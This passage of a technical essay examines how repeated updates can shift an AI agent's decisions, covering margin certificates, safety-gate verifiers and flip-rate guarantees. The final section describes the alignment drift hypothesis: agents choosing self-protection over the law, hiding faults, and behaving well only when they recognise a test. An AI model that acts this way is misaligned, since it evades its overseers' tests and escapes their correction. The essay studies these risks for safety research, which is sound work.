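The set of actions has to stay the same too. Suppose the agent scored "reply" at 0.90 and "pass to a human" at 0.30, and an update adds a refund tool that scores 0.95. The agent now issues a refund, even though no old score has changed (so ε is zero) and the old margin was 0.60. As Lonkar points out, an agent's behaviour depends on its prompts, memory, tools and permissions as well as its model. Engineers could also change what a tool does without changing its name or its score.

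### How updates add up

Suppose all these conditions hold and the agent receives many updates, each moving any score by up to 0.05. In one situation, the original margin is 1.0. By the 2ε result, this margin must exceed twice the total change to guarantee that the agent chooses the same action.

| Number of updates | Largest total change in a score | Margin that rules out a flip | Does 1.0 suffice? |
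|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | above 0.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.25 | above 0.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.45 | above 0.9 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | above 1.0 | No |
| 20 | 1.00 | above 2.0 | No |

In the worst case, every update lowers the leader's score by 0.05 and raises its rival's by 0.05. The leader is still 0.1 ahead after nine updates. The tenth produces a tie, and the eleventh puts the rival ahead.

Random updates would take much longer to do this. If each update moved each score up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, the chance of a tie after ten updates would be about one in a million. After 100 updates, the rival would be ahead about 7% of the time. But if an agent keeps training towards the same goal, its updates may push the same scores in the same direction every time, so the worst case is a better guide for that agent.

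### Comparing each version with the one before

Many teams compare a new version only with its predecessor. In the worst case above, this company would find after every update that no score had moved by more than 0.05. It would see one flip, at an exact tie, and might accept it because the new action scored almost as well as the old one. After 20 updates, every check would have passed, but the rival would lead by 1.0. The agent would then choose an action that the original version scored 1.0 lower, and further updates could widen the gap without limit. The argument that flips between near-ties are harmless fails here because the check uses scores that have already drifted.

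A check that allowed no flips would prevent this drift on the tested inputs, because if each version makes the same choices as the one before, the last must match the first. Drift comes from tolerating some flips. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends a permanent set of regression tests and measures how often consecutive versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or authorising an action. It flags each changed choice for inspection rather than counting it as a failure. If the inspectors accept changes on 1% of requests each time, after 100 updates the agent could differ from the original on every request.

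Usama and Qadir measured this kind of drift in two language models that answered multiple-choice questions. Before each update, they declared which questions it should affect, and counted any changed decision elsewhere as *leakage*. Each model received four updates in a row, covering medicine, law, a rule for filing news articles and a set of edited facts. Outside all the declared areas, drift from the original model reached 19.0% for one model and 41.1% for the other. Drift fell to 4.3% and 5.8% with a second training method that penalised changes to the model's choice probabilities on ordinary prompts.

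For the second method, adding up the certified limits for the four updates gave drift limits of 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the final models directly with the originals gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%, and this comparison also prevents drift from going unnoticed.

Lonkar compares every new version with a fixed reference on the abilities that developers want to protect. If developers replace the reference, they must test the new one against the old, and the permitted losses add up. With a tolerance of 0.02 per comparison on a scale from 0 to 1, ten replacements plus the comparison of a new version with the latest reference would allow a total loss of 0.22.

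In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) avoid this accumulation by calculating a region of weights in which a model's average error on a task stays below a set limit. Later updates must stay in the overlap of the regions for all earlier tasks. The error limits hold however many updates follow, but each new task can shrink the overlap, leaving less room for learning.

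Comparing a modified agent with the original works only if the test measures the right thing. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of updates for which a time-limited test gives misleading results. In a ten-task example, the original program solves every task, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, it scores 5 points but can no longer do half of the tasks. Comparing this program directly with the original on the same test would show a large improvement. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

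### Scrivens's verifier

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own weights and a *gate* that accepts or rejects each one. A gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe by their features will sometimes accept an unsafe one if the two kinds overlap. A gate strict enough to keep the total risk low also rejects most improvements. In one calculation covering a million proposals, if the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change add up to 1, its chances of accepting a safe one add up to at most 87.

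Scrivens proposes proving that a whole region of weights is safe. The example is a robot that steers around obstacles on a fixed list of journeys. Let m be the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, so that moving the weights by a distance x moves no point on the path by more than Lx. The verifier accepts new weights if their distance from the original weights is less than

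r = m/L.

The path then moves by less than L·r = m, so the robot can't hit an obstacle on any of those journeys. As with a threshold rule, there is no factor of 2, because only the path moves.

In the companion paper *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested the method on a controller with 240 weights. All 200 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, and each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation. But the region was tiny, with a radius of 0.0073. When Scrivens proposed changes as large as those used to test other kinds of gate, the verifier accepted none of them.

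The region is even smaller when it is calculated from a proven bound on the constant L instead of a measured estimate. For a controller with 17,408 weights, measurements suggested that L was 8.5, but the proven bound was 6,533, which makes the radius about 770 times smaller.

Some of this caution is unavoidable. Moser and colleagues prove that if programs may run for any length of time, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A program could run the gate on itself, then fail if accepted and succeed if rejected.

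### What the GPT-2 result depends on

Scrivens also applied the verifier to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, allowing changes to 147,456 added weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity (lower is better) stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it.

Scrivens describes the guarantee as conditional, because the constant is an estimate. It is calculated by changing the weights in 100 random directions, measuring the effect on perplexity and multiplying the steepest measured slope by five. With 147,456 weights, random directions can easily miss the steep ones. If perplexity changed linearly with the weights, the slope in a typical random direction would be only 1/384 of the true maximum, since 384 is the square root of 147,456. The steepest of 100 would be about 1/140 of the maximum,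 so even after multiplying by five, the estimate would be about 28 times too low. This underestimate matters for real updates because training tends to follow steep directions.

The formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens limited it to 2.53, half the overall size of the weights. The 50 successful tests therefore covered only a small part of the region the formula allows. Scrivens also derives constants for language models mathematically, and for a network with GPT-2's dimensions, these allow only three or four training steps.

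The definition of safety is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants the modified agent to take the same actions. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it would stay within a factor of two if a tenth of the tokens became 1,000 times less likely and the rest stayed the same. A model could pass this test and still choose different tokens from the original in many places.

To go beyond one region, Scrivens checks the new version's safety and draws another region around it. Each check measures the distance to the obstacles again, so small losses of safety can't build up unnoticed on the listed journeys, but the agent's behaviour can still drift a long way. In a test with a robot arm, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions as the arm learned to move closer to the obstacles. In one of five runs, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes. A valid constant would have prevented this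 in the situations it covered, so the estimated constant was probably too low.

The companion paper's largest test was a 200-step training run of Qwen2.5-7B. The weights moved 234 times the radius of a single region, and the model passed all 42 safety checks, which used ten prompts each. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts per check, 20 of 49 checks failed, and the final model failed too. The margin in these tests was 1.0, which seems to be the share of prompts the model handled safely. With ten prompts, that share can change only in jumps of 0.1, so we can't use a Lipschitz constant to show that small changes in the weights won't affect it.

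### Does the constant exist for discrete actions?

The robot's path can have a Lipschitz constant because its motor commands vary smoothly with its weights. An agent that picks from a list by argmax usually has no such constant, because its actions jump when the top scores tie.

The scores may still have a constant. If moving the weights by a distance x changes no score by more than Lx, the choice stays the same within a radius of

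r = m/(2L),

where m is now the margin between the best option and the next. To cover many situations at once, m must be the smallest margin in any of them. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of 1,000 is typically about 0.001. With L = 10, the radius is then about 0.00005. For a million situations it is a thousand times smaller, and a single exact tie reduces it to zero.

A practical certificate therefore requires a compromise. It can exclude near-ties, allow a limited number of flips, or replace argmax with softmax, whose choice probabilities do have a constant of L/(2T). It can also certify a property other than the action, such as safety, since a robot that switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right may be equally safe. The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues does this by bounding average error across a whole region of weights,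 without requiring each answer to stay the same.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Suppose the payment agent handles a million requests, and in 500 of them it could send a large, irreversible payment. The table compares what different guarantees would allow in those 500.

| Guarantee | Example | What could happen in the 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No flips where margins are large | No flip where the margin is above 0.1 | No flips if all 500 margins are above 0.1; any below it may flip |
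| Bounded flip rate | At most 0.1% of all requests flip | All 500 may flip |
| Bounded change in probabilities | No set of actions gains more than 0.001 in probability in any situation | Up to 0.5 additional wrong payments on average |

The margin guarantee is most useful if the company can list its high-stakes situations and check each one. It offers no protection when a high-stakes decision is also a close one, or when the update moves scores by more than the company assumed. After Usama and Qadir trained models on medicine or law, 50–60% of near-ties on other subjects flipped. Even when the top choice was at least about 3,000 times as likely as the runner-up (a log-probability gap of more than 8), 0.1–0.4% of decisions flipped.

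Training can also shift many decisions in the same direction. The news-filing rule required models to file science articles under business, which meant choosing option C instead of D. Training on this rule also made the models more likely to choose C on unrelated questions, and one model changed 21.8% of its decisions outside news. Small margins predicted these flips much less well than those from the medical and legal updates. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the 21.8% rate fell to 7.9%.

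A bounded flip rate is easier to measure, but it is an average. The example allows 1,000 flips, more than enough to change every large payment decision. Usama and Qadir found the same problem with edited facts: a certificate could look good on average even though the update had rewritten a whole group of answers. Testing the important group separately avoids this problem. If 149 randomly chosen payment decisions show no flips, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such decisions have changed. At 500 such decisions per million requests, collecting 149 takes about 300,000 requests.

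A limit on changes in action probabilities covers rare situations if it holds in every one of them. It still allows an action the original agent never took to occur once in a thousand decisions, which gives that action about a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 3,000 such decisions. For softmax agents, the earlier exp(span/T) limit on proportional increases in an action's probability is more useful here.

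A limit on only the average change can hide flips, just as a flip rate can. Usama and Qadir prove that a flip in the most probable option requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the top two probabilities. If the agent gives one action 90% and another 10%, g is 0.8, so keeping the divergence below 0.32 in that situation rules out a flip. Keeping the average divergence across situations at 0.01 would not guarantee this, because about 3% of situations could have a divergence of 0.32 while the rest had none.

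### The alignment drift hypothesis

These guarantees are about whether an agent keeps making the same choices. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether repeated modification might push an agent in a harmful direction. Their *alignment drift hypothesis* is that an initially aligned AI system, one that behaves as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. They suggest that selecting for systems that appear aligned might not prevent this if developers keep relying on the same imperfect tests.

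Their argument starts from the idea that alignment is a very specific state, so random changes are more likely to disturb it than to preserve it. Developers correct the misalignment they detect, but the cases their tests miss survive and accumulate. Clymer and colleagues raise the obvious objection that misalignment that escapes detection is also a very specific state. The hypothesis therefore holds only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and they know of no experiment that has tested this.

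In one simulation of 10,000 agents, developers removed those they caught drifting. Alignment fell only logarithmically with the number of rounds, because the agents that drifted fastest were removed early. The result depended heavily on how many of the initial agents rarely drifted. In another model, alignment persisted if fooling the detector also made the agent less capable.

They also fine-tuned two language models and gave them choices between obeying the law and protecting themselves. One model hardly drifted, while the other became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents, and they guess that overall it will be wrong or not matter much, but they still consider it a real possibility for more powerful systems.

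Checking margins against the original agent's could help detect gradual drift. Suppose an agent prefers reporting a fault to hiding it by a margin of 5, and after several updates the margin is 1. Its behaviour hasn't changed yet, but the developers have a warning. Comparing each version only with the previous one might show just a small change each time.

The check wouldn't reveal misalignment that the original agent already had. It could also miss an agent that recognises test situations and acts differently elsewhere, because its scores in deployment would differ from those the developers measured. If developers repeatedly retrained the agent until its margins looked right, they would be selecting for performance on another fixed and imperfect test, and the hypothesis predicts that such selection will eventually fail.
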